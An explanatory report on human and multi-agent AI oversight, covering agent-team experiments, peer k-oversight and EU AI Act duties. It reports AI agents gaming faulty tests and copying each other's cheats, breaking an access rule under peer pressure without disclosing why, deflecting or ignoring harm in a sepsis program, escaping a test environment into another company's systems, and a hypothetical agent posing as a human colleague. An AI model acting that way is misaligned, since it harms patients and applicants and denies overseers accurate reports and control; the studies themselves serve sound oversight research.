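The second person made no significant difference. On average, crews and individuals missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If a person working alone misses 1.85 events, two people whose misses are independent should together miss about 0.6. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a gain that large, but it might not have detected a smaller one.

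This does not show that crew members relaxed because they had a partner. Only the pilot could press the response buttons, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. The co-pilot may have been too busy to add much, while the pilot stayed as attentive as someone working alone. The experiment is still a fair test of a common workplace arrangement, in which the second reviewer has another job to do.

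Explaining the errors that people make with automation helped students more than telling them that they must verify the aid's instructions. Students given the explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for those told they must verify and 3.84 for those told only that they could. The explanation did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen, which did not show students which ones to doubt, had no significant effect on either kind of error.

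### When passing the work on pays off

A second review is more promising when the first reviewer asks for it because of a specific doubt. The managers in Wiles's subgroup found fewer errors under the AI-employee label but also asked for help more often, so the total caught after a second review could have been higher or lower under that label. Nobody carried out those second reviews, but the published figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that a second reviewer catches the same share of the remaining errors under both labels, and that managers who ask for help miss as many errors as those who don't.

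| Share of remaining errors the second reviewer catches | Total caught, AI tool | Total caught, AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 40% |
| 37% | 49% | 49% |
| 60% | 56% | 60% |

The two labels leave the same number of errors if the second reviewer catches about 37% of those remaining after the first review, which is also the share that managers in this subgroup caught under the AI-tool label. An equally careful colleague could therefore make up for the weaker first review, but not one who relaxed after seeing the manager's approval. This would also take more of the colleague's time.

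The maintainer therefore helps a colleague more by saying what she has and hasn't tested than by asking for "another look". If the colleague knows she has only rerun the supplied example, he or she can test a refund instead. Otherwise the colleague may rerun the same example, and both approvals will be based on the same test.

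## Agents that check one another

The second reviewer can also be another agent. In the maintainer's channel, one agent wrote the change, another read it and a third ran the tests, so two agents had apparently checked the work before she saw it. How much this protects her depends on whether any of them looked at the software as a whole, and on how each agent reacts to what the others do.

### A program that decides who gets treated

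In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of agents to write a program that reads an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether to discharge the patient or treat them for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

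No program could catch 95% of the sepsis cases and stay within the budget. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody else. The budget paid for only 14 treatments, so a program that stayed within it would miss at least half the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how much of each to give up.

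Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message one another, but they shared a folder of files, and any of them could run the whole program or edit it.

The sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five Anthropic models in the study, than for a single Mythos agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

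According to the published differences, another arrangement of the Mythos team caught 84 percentage points more than the ordinary team. No program can catch more than 100%, so the ordinary team caught at most 16% on average, or about four of the 28 patients. Single Mythos agents did far better, catching between 60% and 75%, but still fell well short of the goal.

On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had a gap of 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. An employer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave by testing one agent or by testing the team on a different task.

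### Testing, finding and fixing

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read every agent's transcript and label what the agent had done:

| Behaviour | What counted | Teams, compared with single agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | Ran the complete program on real patient data and saw the results | Less often |
| Discovered harm | Saw the program miss many sepsis cases | Less often (27% of team runs, averaged over the models) |
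| Attempted a fix | Changed the code, or asked another agent to, after seeing the harm | Less often |
| Deflected | Acknowledged the harm but said that another agent should fix it | More often |
| Rationalised | Argued that the harm did not need fixing | More often |
| Ignored | Saw the harm and did none of the last three | More often |

A run counted as tested if any agent in it had run the test, and the same rule applied to discovering harm and attempting a fix. A team therefore had nine chances to do each of these things, compared with one for a single agent, which makes the teams' lower rates more striking. In Darley and Latané's experiment, by contrast, the chance that somebody helped before the victim's voice cut out hardly changed with the size of the group.

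The paper's regression suggests that single agents attempted a fix roughly 36 percentage points more often than teams with the same model and the same record of testing and discovery. Adding attempted fixes to the regression reduces the single agent's advantage by 0.129, and an attempted fix is associated with a score 0.358 higher. Dividing the first number by the second gives the estimate. The difference was probably larger among runs in which somebody discovered harm, because a run without a discovery cannot include a fix.

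Across the five models, single agents caught on average 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Accounting for testing, discovery and fixing reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically explain 84% of it. On the news task, they explained only 16% of the gap, and this result was not quite statistically significant.

Even the 84% depends on the model's labels. The researchers told the labelling model how many sepsis cases each finished program had missed, to show it what harm looked like. They also told it to support every label with an exact quotation and to answer "no" when in doubt. But a labeller given the result may look harder for evidence that fits it, and the regression then uses those labels to explain the same result. The quotation rule also misses any agent that noticed a problem but wrote nothing about it. The paper reports no comparison with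 human labels, and the labelling model comes from the same company as the agents it judged.

Srinivasan and colleagues add that they assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the 84% is not a measured causal effect. The gap between teams and single agents does not depend on the labels, because the researchers calculated it from the finished programs.

The researchers' name for this pattern, "diffusion of responsibility", may also be slightly misleading. As they acknowledge, a coder that writes only its own part is following instructions, whereas nobody had given the students in the bystander experiment a narrower job. In another arrangement, the researchers told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. This did not reliably close the gap, so narrow instructions cannot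 be the whole explanation.

### One agent in charge of safety

Having the agents review one another did not close the gap either. The researchers tried separate reviewers for each coder, coders who reviewed each other's work, and reviews by the manager. They then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The reviews may have failed because a reviewer had to approve each part before its coder could finish, and the complete program may not have existed by then.

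Two measures worked much better in combination. First, the manager wrote a document that set out what the whole system had to do to be safe, and shared it with every coder. Second, the manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. The table shows how many percentage points more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team:

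| Model | Single agent | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59 | +54 | +79 | +84 |
| Opus 4.7 | +36 | +16 | +23 | +29 |
| Opus 4.6 | +35 | +7 | +38 | +36 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +1 | +5 | +16 | +19 |
| Opus 4.1 | +5 | +11 | −1 | +11 |

The lead seems to have worked by getting someone to test and repair the system, since testing and repair explain 76% of its benefit. They explain only 6% of the document's benefit. The researchers infer that the document made the coders more cautious about their own parts of the system, which would explain why the two measures work well together.

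The lead's authority may matter as much as its assignment. In another arrangement, coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, which would decide what to do, but this also failed to close the gap. The manager could read the files but not edit them, so it could only ask a coder to make the repair.

The improvement adds about $310 to the task's average cost per patient. With both the document and the lead, teams caught an average of 32 percentage points more cases, which means treating about nine more of the 28 patients with sepsis, at an extra $3,500 each. The $310 excludes the cost of any healthy people whom a more cautious program also treats. The lead is one of the existing coders, so the team does not grow, but the lead's tests and repairs take more computing.

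The results on other tasks were less consistent. On the news task, a safety lead alone made almost no difference, while the lead and document together recovered about two-thirds of the gap. In a third task, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, teams that added an independent ethics lead wrote proposals that a model scored as more ethical than a single agent's. All of these tests used Anthropic's models, so the results may not apply to other companies' models.

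### Peer k-oversight

A single safety lead leaves the team exposed if that agent fails. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, propose spreading responsibility to guarantee a minimum number of responsible agents. They define an agent as responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, the agent had a plan that would have prevented harm whatever the others did. A decision procedure has peer k-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome it can reach.

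They illustrate this with three factories that must each dump a load of pollution into one of two nearby lakes. The first can use lake A or B, the second B or C, and the third A or C. If two loads go into the same lake, its fish die. The factories choose in order, and each knows what the earlier ones chose.

If the first factory chooses A and the second chooses B, the third can save all the fish by choosing C, so it is responsible for the deaths if it chooses A. If the first chooses A and the second chooses C, fish die whatever the third chooses, so the third is not responsible. The first two are not responsible either, because neither could have guaranteed a safe outcome when it chose. Six of the eight possible sequences kill fish, and in four of those six nobody is responsible. The authors call this a responsibility gap.

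Changing who controls the factories can close the gap. If one company runs the second and third factories, it can save the fish whatever the first factory does. It is therefore responsible whenever the fish die, and the procedure has one-oversight. Putting the first and second factories under one company would not help, because the third factory could still ruin any plan that company made.

The example needs more room for error to give two-oversight. Suppose there are six factories, two for each pair of lakes, and it takes four loads to kill the fish in a lake. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. Each agent can put one load in each lake, and the other can then add at most two to any lake, so no lake gets more than three. If fish die, either agent could have prevented it alone. Dividing the six factories among three agents also gives two-oversight,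 so adding a third agent doesn't strengthen the guarantee.

Mohsen and Naumov prove in general that if any division of control gives *k*-oversight, some division among just *k* agents does too. They number each point in the process by roughly how many avoidable mistakes separate it from certain harm. One agent makes every decision at the points numbered 1, another at the points numbered 2, and so on. A process that starts at *k* can reach harm only by passing down through every number, and each agent can refuse to take the step down from its own number.

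A computer can quickly work out whether such a division exists. But it might be awkward in a real organisation, because control of the same job could pass between agents depending on what had happened earlier.

### A release that needs two approvals

Suppose a software release goes out only if agent A approves it and agent B then approves it too. If a harmful release goes out, both agents are responsible, because each could have stopped it by refusing, whatever the other did. The procedure therefore has two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov note that two-oversight is closely related to separation of duty in information security, where different people must carry out the crucial steps of a process.

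Now suppose the release is an urgent fix, and the harm is that it does not go out. If both agents refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have released the fix alone. If A approves and B refuses, B is responsible, because B's approval would have released it.

The result is stranger if A refuses and B then approves. A's refusal alone blocked the fix, but A is not responsible under this definition, because when A decided, B might still have refused. The paper discusses another definition, under which an agent is responsible if its action removed the last chance of avoiding harm. A is responsible under that definition, but when agents act in turn, it never allows more than one of them to be responsible.

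Letting either agent approve a release reverses the problem:

| Rule | A harmful release goes out | An urgent fix stays blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | Both are responsible | B is responsible if A approved, otherwise nobody |
| Either can approve | B is responsible if A refused, otherwise nobody | Both are responsible |
| One agent decides | That agent is responsible | That agent is responsible |

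When both approvals are necessary, no division of control can give two-oversight for urgent fixes, because a single refusal blocks them. The best a team can do is one-oversight, with one agent holding both approvals, but that agent would then be the only check on harmful releases. A team could use different rules for urgent fixes and ordinary releases, but it would need a reliable way to tell them apart, because a harmful change could be labelled as an urgent fix.

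### Being able to prevent harm

Mohsen and Naumov present two-oversight as a defence against one rogue agent. This works only if the other agent uses its power. If two agents each used their power only half the time, they would let many dangerous cases through, as human reviewers do when they relax, even though the arrangement would still have two-oversight.

The definition also assumes that an agent can recognise the point it has reached and knows which outcomes are harmful. A reviewer who does not realise that a release is harmful is still responsible under the definition, because they could have refused it. This may be reasonable for assigning blame afterwards, but it does not help much to predict whether the reviewer will catch the next harmful release.

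The sepsis teams had the power to prevent harm. Any coder could edit the whole program, and whichever coder edited it last could have repaired it. Srinivasan and colleagues write that an earlier formal paper by Naumov and Jia Tao examines whether agents could have prevented an outcome, while their own experiments test whether agents that would prevent a harm when alone fail to do so in a team.

### Teammates who change their minds

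One agent's failure can make the next agent more likely to fail. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent recognised that this was outside its task but argued for continuing, with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment on such behaviour there. The Japanese technology site @IT dates its release to 12 October 2026. An agent on a finance team had to write a report, but the file it needed was in a folder that its instructions told it not to open. It could obey only by reporting that it was blocked and asking for help. Before each step, the agent read a message board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had written all the teammates' messages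 in advance.

The teammates first said they would respect the rule. Some later said they had reconsidered and opened the file, but they gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same. The agent opened the folder in 44% of runs when no teammate changed its mind, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did. If real agents influence one another like this, adding more agents protects a rule least when several have already broken it.

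Direct urging had the opposite effect. In a separate series of runs, the agent broke the rule 33% of the time without any urging. The rate fell to 11% when teammates insisted the restriction no longer applied and said several of them had already read the file, to 9% when they argued that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and to 17% when a teammate asked the agent to return a favour. In reply to one of these appeals, the agent called the rule "categorical".

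Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, whereas urging is easier to recognise as pressure. This is plausible, but the experiment had no condition in which eight teammates broke the rule from the start without urging anyone else to, so the effect could come from the number of rule-breakers rather than their change of mind. In Lee and Lee's study, human participants who watched agents change sides one after another did not move further than those who faced a steady dissenter.

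In more than 400 violations that followed a reversal, the agent never mentioned its teammates. It gave no explanation in about 90% of these cases, and in the others it cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted. Someone who relied on the agent's account to investigate a single violation would miss the teammates' influence, much as a manager would have missed it when reading most of the explanations by Anthropic's analysts.

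The figures come from one unnamed model in one scenario, which the researchers adjusted so that the agent would break the rule about half the time to begin with. A model that almost never broke the rule alone might react less. Check Point also sells software that monitors AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in showing that agents influence one another in ways that do not appear in their own logs. Both points are reasons to want an independent replication, though neither explains away the rise from 44% to 98% between otherwise identical runs.

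Other research suggests that urging does not always backfire. According to a 2026 article in the South Korean newspaper 서울신문, *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개*, researchers tested six models on 3,360 workplace tasks. In some, other agents advised skipping safety steps, a boss ordered the agent to act first and get approval later, or the agent's memory contained past exceptions to the rules. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of tasks with none of these influences, 60.1% with two and 50.3% with all three. These figures do not show how much the other agents' advice contributed.

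### Cheats that spread after rejection

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on a similar effect, with more models and 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty and rejected correct code. They could report the fault or submit honest code that failed, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. In most experiments, agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions and whether the system had accepted them.

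With GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Some other models were also influenced, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs. These differences between models are a good reason not to treat Check Point's 98% as typical of agents.

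Vaid also added an AI reviewer that read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. Still, 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat in the record, almost always marked as rejected, also cheated. It is unclear how many of them were copying, because 33% of agents in another experiment cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. But in other tests, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected. A reviewer can therefore keep bad code out of the product while other agents still see it.

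An agent might copy a cheat for at least two reasons. It may take acceptance of the cheat as permission, and agents did copy the cheat less when only its label changed from accepted to rejected. The cheat also shows the agent a method that works on these problems, which honest code could not solve. This second reason may not apply to tasks that an agent can complete honestly.

### When one agent objects

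Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. When one agent posted in the team chat that the test was faulty and cited the rule, the number who cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. An endorsement from the cheater made no difference. The effect of the warnings resembles that of a truthful partner in Asch's experiments, although the warnings also gave agents a reason they could check.

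Warnings were much less effective, however, if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

An agent that objects may also lose the argument when it is right. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents discussed each problem for four rounds. On difficult knowledge and mathematics questions, the teams scored 8% to 38% below their best member, and they fell short even when the researchers told them which agent was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did so more. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, according to earlier research the paper cites.

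The same tendency to compromise protected the teams from sabotage, so one agent instructed to ruin the result did little damage. This seems to conflict with Vaid's finding that a single accepted cheat could spread. The results probably differ because the saboteur offered the other agents nothing useful, while the cheat solved a problem they all had.

A safety lead may therefore need the power to change the files, even if it is right and known as the expert. Rank may matter too. In a study described in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, agents playing subordinates gave way more easily to agents playing their bosses, and more often carried out their unsafe requests. The safety lead on the sepsis teams was one of the manager's own coders, so it might have given way if the manager had insisted on saving money. The ethics lead on the consulting teams avoided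 this problem because it sat outside the normal chain of command.

Laurmaa recommends enforcing access rules with permissions that an agent cannot override. If the finance agent had been unable to open the folder, its teammates' reversals could not have led it to read the file. In the terms of peer k-oversight, such a permission removes a route to harm, so the team doesn't have to rely on any agent to refuse it. But permissions work only for rules that software can check. Somebody still has to run the sepsis program on real patients' records, for example, to find out how many cases it misses.

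## How the EU AI Act divides oversight

The EU AI Act partly determines who has to make such checks. It entered into force in August 2024, and most of its duties concern AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Suppose a company's hiring team uses three screening agents from one supplier. Each agent rates all 600 applications for a job, and the 20 with the best ratings go on a shortlist, which a recruiter approves. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 Deployer Obligations* lists CV-screening tools among the employment uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the three agents would normally be high-risk.

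### Supplier, company and recruiter

The supplier is the provider, because it developed the agents and sells them under its own name. The company is the deployer, because it uses them under its own authority. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a deployer decides whether to use a system and for what purpose, but doesn't need technical control of it. The recruiter acts on the company's instructions, so she is not a separate deployer. The company would remain the deployer even if she were a freelancer. But if the company paid an agency to fill the job and had no say in how the agency used AI, the agency would probably be the deployer.

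*Article 25* of the amended Act, as published online by the Commission, lists three ways a deployer can become the provider. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A company that bought general office agents and used them to rank applicants would become a provider in the third way.

A substantial modification is, roughly, a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. If the hiring team let each agent read the other two agents' ratings before giving its own, the agents would probably agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence. It is hard to say whether this change would be a substantial modification. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the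 EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on the question in June 2026.

If it is, the company takes on the provider's duties, including designing the oversight that its own staff will carry out. The supplier is no longer the provider of that system, but it must give the company the necessary technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and provide access for testing. The supplier does not have these duties if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company that ignored such a statement and used office agents for hiring could therefore have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to meet them.

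### What the recruiter must be able to do

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the agents or specify measures for the company using them to put in place.

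*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, sets out the duties of the company using the system. The company must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk, it must suspend its use and notify the supplier and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system in decisions about them.

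Some of these duties are easier to meet formally than in practice. A training slide about automation bias may make the recruiter aware of it, but explaining typical errors helped Skitka's students more than telling them to verify. The recruiter's authority can also be too narrow, because she can remove anyone from the shortlist but never sees the 580 applicants the agents left off it. If the agents wrongly excluded 5% of them, 29 good applicants would be missing from the list she approves.

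She could read a random sample of the excluded applications. If she read 50, she would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of drawing at least one of the 29, though she would still have to recognise the mistake. Neither article specifically requires such a sample. A supplier could offer one to meet its duty to let overseers monitor the system for anomalies.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The checks must be separate because a second person who sees the first one's answer may repeat it. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Article 14 sets no minimum for hiring, so one recruiter can approve a shortlist alone.

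### An agent that poses as a colleague

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission adds that an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. A vague word such as "assistant" does not meet the requirement, and neither does a human-like presentation that may mislead people. One of the agents could mislead the hiring team, for example, by appearing in its channel as "Anna", with a photograph of a woman, and writing that she has read all the applications and agrees with the other two reviewers.

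An exception applies if the interaction with AI is obvious. One of the Commission's examples is an internal HR assistant for trained staff who know that they are using AI. The supplier could rely on this exception for plainly labelled agents that only the recruiter uses. It would have more difficulty with Anna, because the exception covers only cases with "almost no doubt left", and a human profile picture makes it less obvious that Anna is an AI. A manager who joins the channel for one appointment might also not know that Anna is an agent.

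Article 50's duty to tell people they are dealing with AI does not cover messages between agents that are not meant to reach a person either. It also does not apply if a colleague reads an agent's assessment and sends it to the recruiter as her own view, because the recruiter has no direct contact with the agent. A separate duty to label AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The analysts who repeated their agents' arguments without mentioning the agents would probably not have broken either rule.

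Disclosure also only partly addresses peer pressure. Song's participants knew they were talking to AI, and some still felt pressure to agree. The guidelines say that agents should disclose themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, including when they rely on another AI's output. That could remind the recruiter that Anna's assessment builds on other ratings, without necessarily revealing that all three agents run on the same model.

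Article 5 bans some forms of manipulation outright. According to *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or are intended to, and that cause harm or are reasonably likely to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the harm must be significant.

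Posing as a human colleague is arguably a deceptive technique. The ban might apply if Anna persuaded the recruiter to reject an applicant by falsely claiming to have interviewed him, provided that losing the chance of a job counted as significant harm. The ban would be much harder to apply to three openly labelled agents that agree because they share a model. Nobody has deceived the recruiter, even if she gives their agreement too much weight.

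### When the rules apply

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the Slovenian regulator. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the two new dates for these duties, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* has the amended timetable for the Act as a whole:

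| Provision | Main duty or ban | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Providers design agents to disclose that they are AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for Annex III uses such as hiring | Providers design for oversight, deployers assign it, and roles can change | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for AI in products that Annex I covers | The same | 2 August 2028 |

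The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Providers of generative systems on the market before August 2026 have until the same day to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, but this grace period does not cover the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

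The supplier of the hiring agents may have to reveal that Anna is an AI, but until December 2027 the Act does not require the company to give the recruiter the training or authority to overrule Anna. Other laws may fill part of this gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act lets member states keep or adopt rules that better protect workers when employers use AI.

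### What the Act leaves to the company

If the company assigns oversight to both the recruiter and the hiring manager, Article 26 requires it to give them both training and authority. It does not require the company to decide which of them reads the excluded applications or stops the agents if something looks wrong, so each may assume that the other is doing these tasks. The company could prevent this by giving each task to a named person, since the article leaves it free to organise its own staff.

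Lawmakers have good reasons not to prescribe one arrangement. A firm with a single recruiter cannot organise its checks as a bank does, and the evidence on missed defects suggests that a mandatory second reviewer might add little. Article 14 therefore requires measures that suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system gives regulators some basis for challenging an arrangement that exists only on paper.

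The Act has no specific rule about how to display agents' agreement either. The supplier's software could show "3 of 3 agents recommend", an average rating, or nothing until the recruiter has recorded her own view. This choice could affect whom she interviews, because people tend to follow visible agreement even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Article 14 addresses automation bias but does not mention the added influence that several matching outputs may have.

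Article 14's general wording might still cover this, because it requires the supplier to enable the recruiter to interpret the output correctly. If the three agents share a model, she misinterprets their output when she takes their agreement for three independent opinions. But the supplier could reply that the individual ratings are clear and that the company should train its staff to read them. The supplier knows how the agents work and the company knows how its staff use the ratings, so each has only part of the information needed to prevent the mistake.

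### Too many cases, and faults that nobody can trace

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, an Australian framework (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes three situations by how much governance the agents share. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may agree on shared rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In the second and third situations, agents can fail in ways that the organisation deploying them cannot prevent alone.

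One danger on their list is oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". The hiring team could face a slower version of this even if it controlled all three agents. If reading one application and the agents' reasons takes five minutes, all 600 would take 50 hours. In an eight-hour day, the recruiter could read 96, or 16%. A fourth agent would give her more to read in the same time. Article 26 requires "necessary support", which could reasonably include enough time, but it sets no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

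A fault may also be impossible to trace to anyone accountable, particularly when the agents belong to different organisations. Suppose an applicant's agent fills in a job application, a job platform's agent converts it to another format, and the hiring company's agents rate the result. A professional licence disappears along the way, and the applicant is rejected. The applicant's agent may have entered the licence in the wrong field, the platform's agent may have dropped it, or the company's agents may have failed to recognise it.

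The company must keep the automatic logs of its high-risk system for at least six months, but only those under its control. These logs may show that the licence was missing when the application arrived, but not who lost it. If each organisation can show only that its own agent correctly handled what it received, the applicant may not know whom to ask for a correction. Reid and colleagues offer a way to analyse such risks but do not measure how common they are. Their framework deals mainly with interactions between agents, so it is less useful for judging how the ratings affect the recruiter.

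### Do the rules fit agents?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act assumes an AI system with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and separate roles for the people responsible for it. They call these assumptions "brittle" for agents that act and adapt on their own. They also criticise the Act for relying on information from providers, which they think cannot solve the "many hands" problem of responsibility divided among several organisations.

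One of their examples is Anthropic's experiment with an agent that ran a vending machine. Better models and tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive, improved the results in Anthropic's offices. But the same system lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it also gave away a games console. Although this is an anecdote about a small shop, it shows why an assessment before sale may not predict how agents will behave with new users, even when one agent supervises another.

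The law's wording adds to the uncertainty. The Act never uses the word "agent", and the Commission considered adding the concept through the Omnibus but decided against it, according to Conventus Law. The Commission's statements about agents and Article 50 therefore come from non-binding guidelines, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The criticism is weaker for the agents in the hiring example than for more independent ones. The shortlist gives the recruiter a clear point at which to accept or reject the agents' work, which is the kind of oversight Article 14 seems designed for. If the agents also questioned applicants, arranged interviews and sent rejections throughout the day, she would have no single decision to approve.

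Baum, Kiener and colleagues offer a partial reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026). They agree that people cannot review every step without losing the benefit of using an agent, and that a review of overall patterns may come too late. They propose that, before the agent starts, a person set rules, limits and conditions for calling in a human, then later inspect the results and revise the rules. They consider this "arguably in line with Article 14". It would supplement the power to intervene, which Article 14 still requires.

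In hiring, the company could forbid the agents to mark applicants down for a career break and require them to refer doubtful cases to the recruiter. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets such rules is morally answerable for the outcome, even without being at fault, because they had the chance to take precautions. An applicant could then demand an explanation from them, but the argument does not settle legal liability. It also does not show who lost the licence when three organisations each set sensible rules for their own agents.

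A rule that refers an application to the recruiter only when the three agents disagree could miss mistakes they all make. If the agents share a model, they may all reject a good applicant for the same bad reason. In addition to disagreements, the company could refer any applicant who meets the job's stated requirements but whom all three agents reject, along with a random sample of the others.
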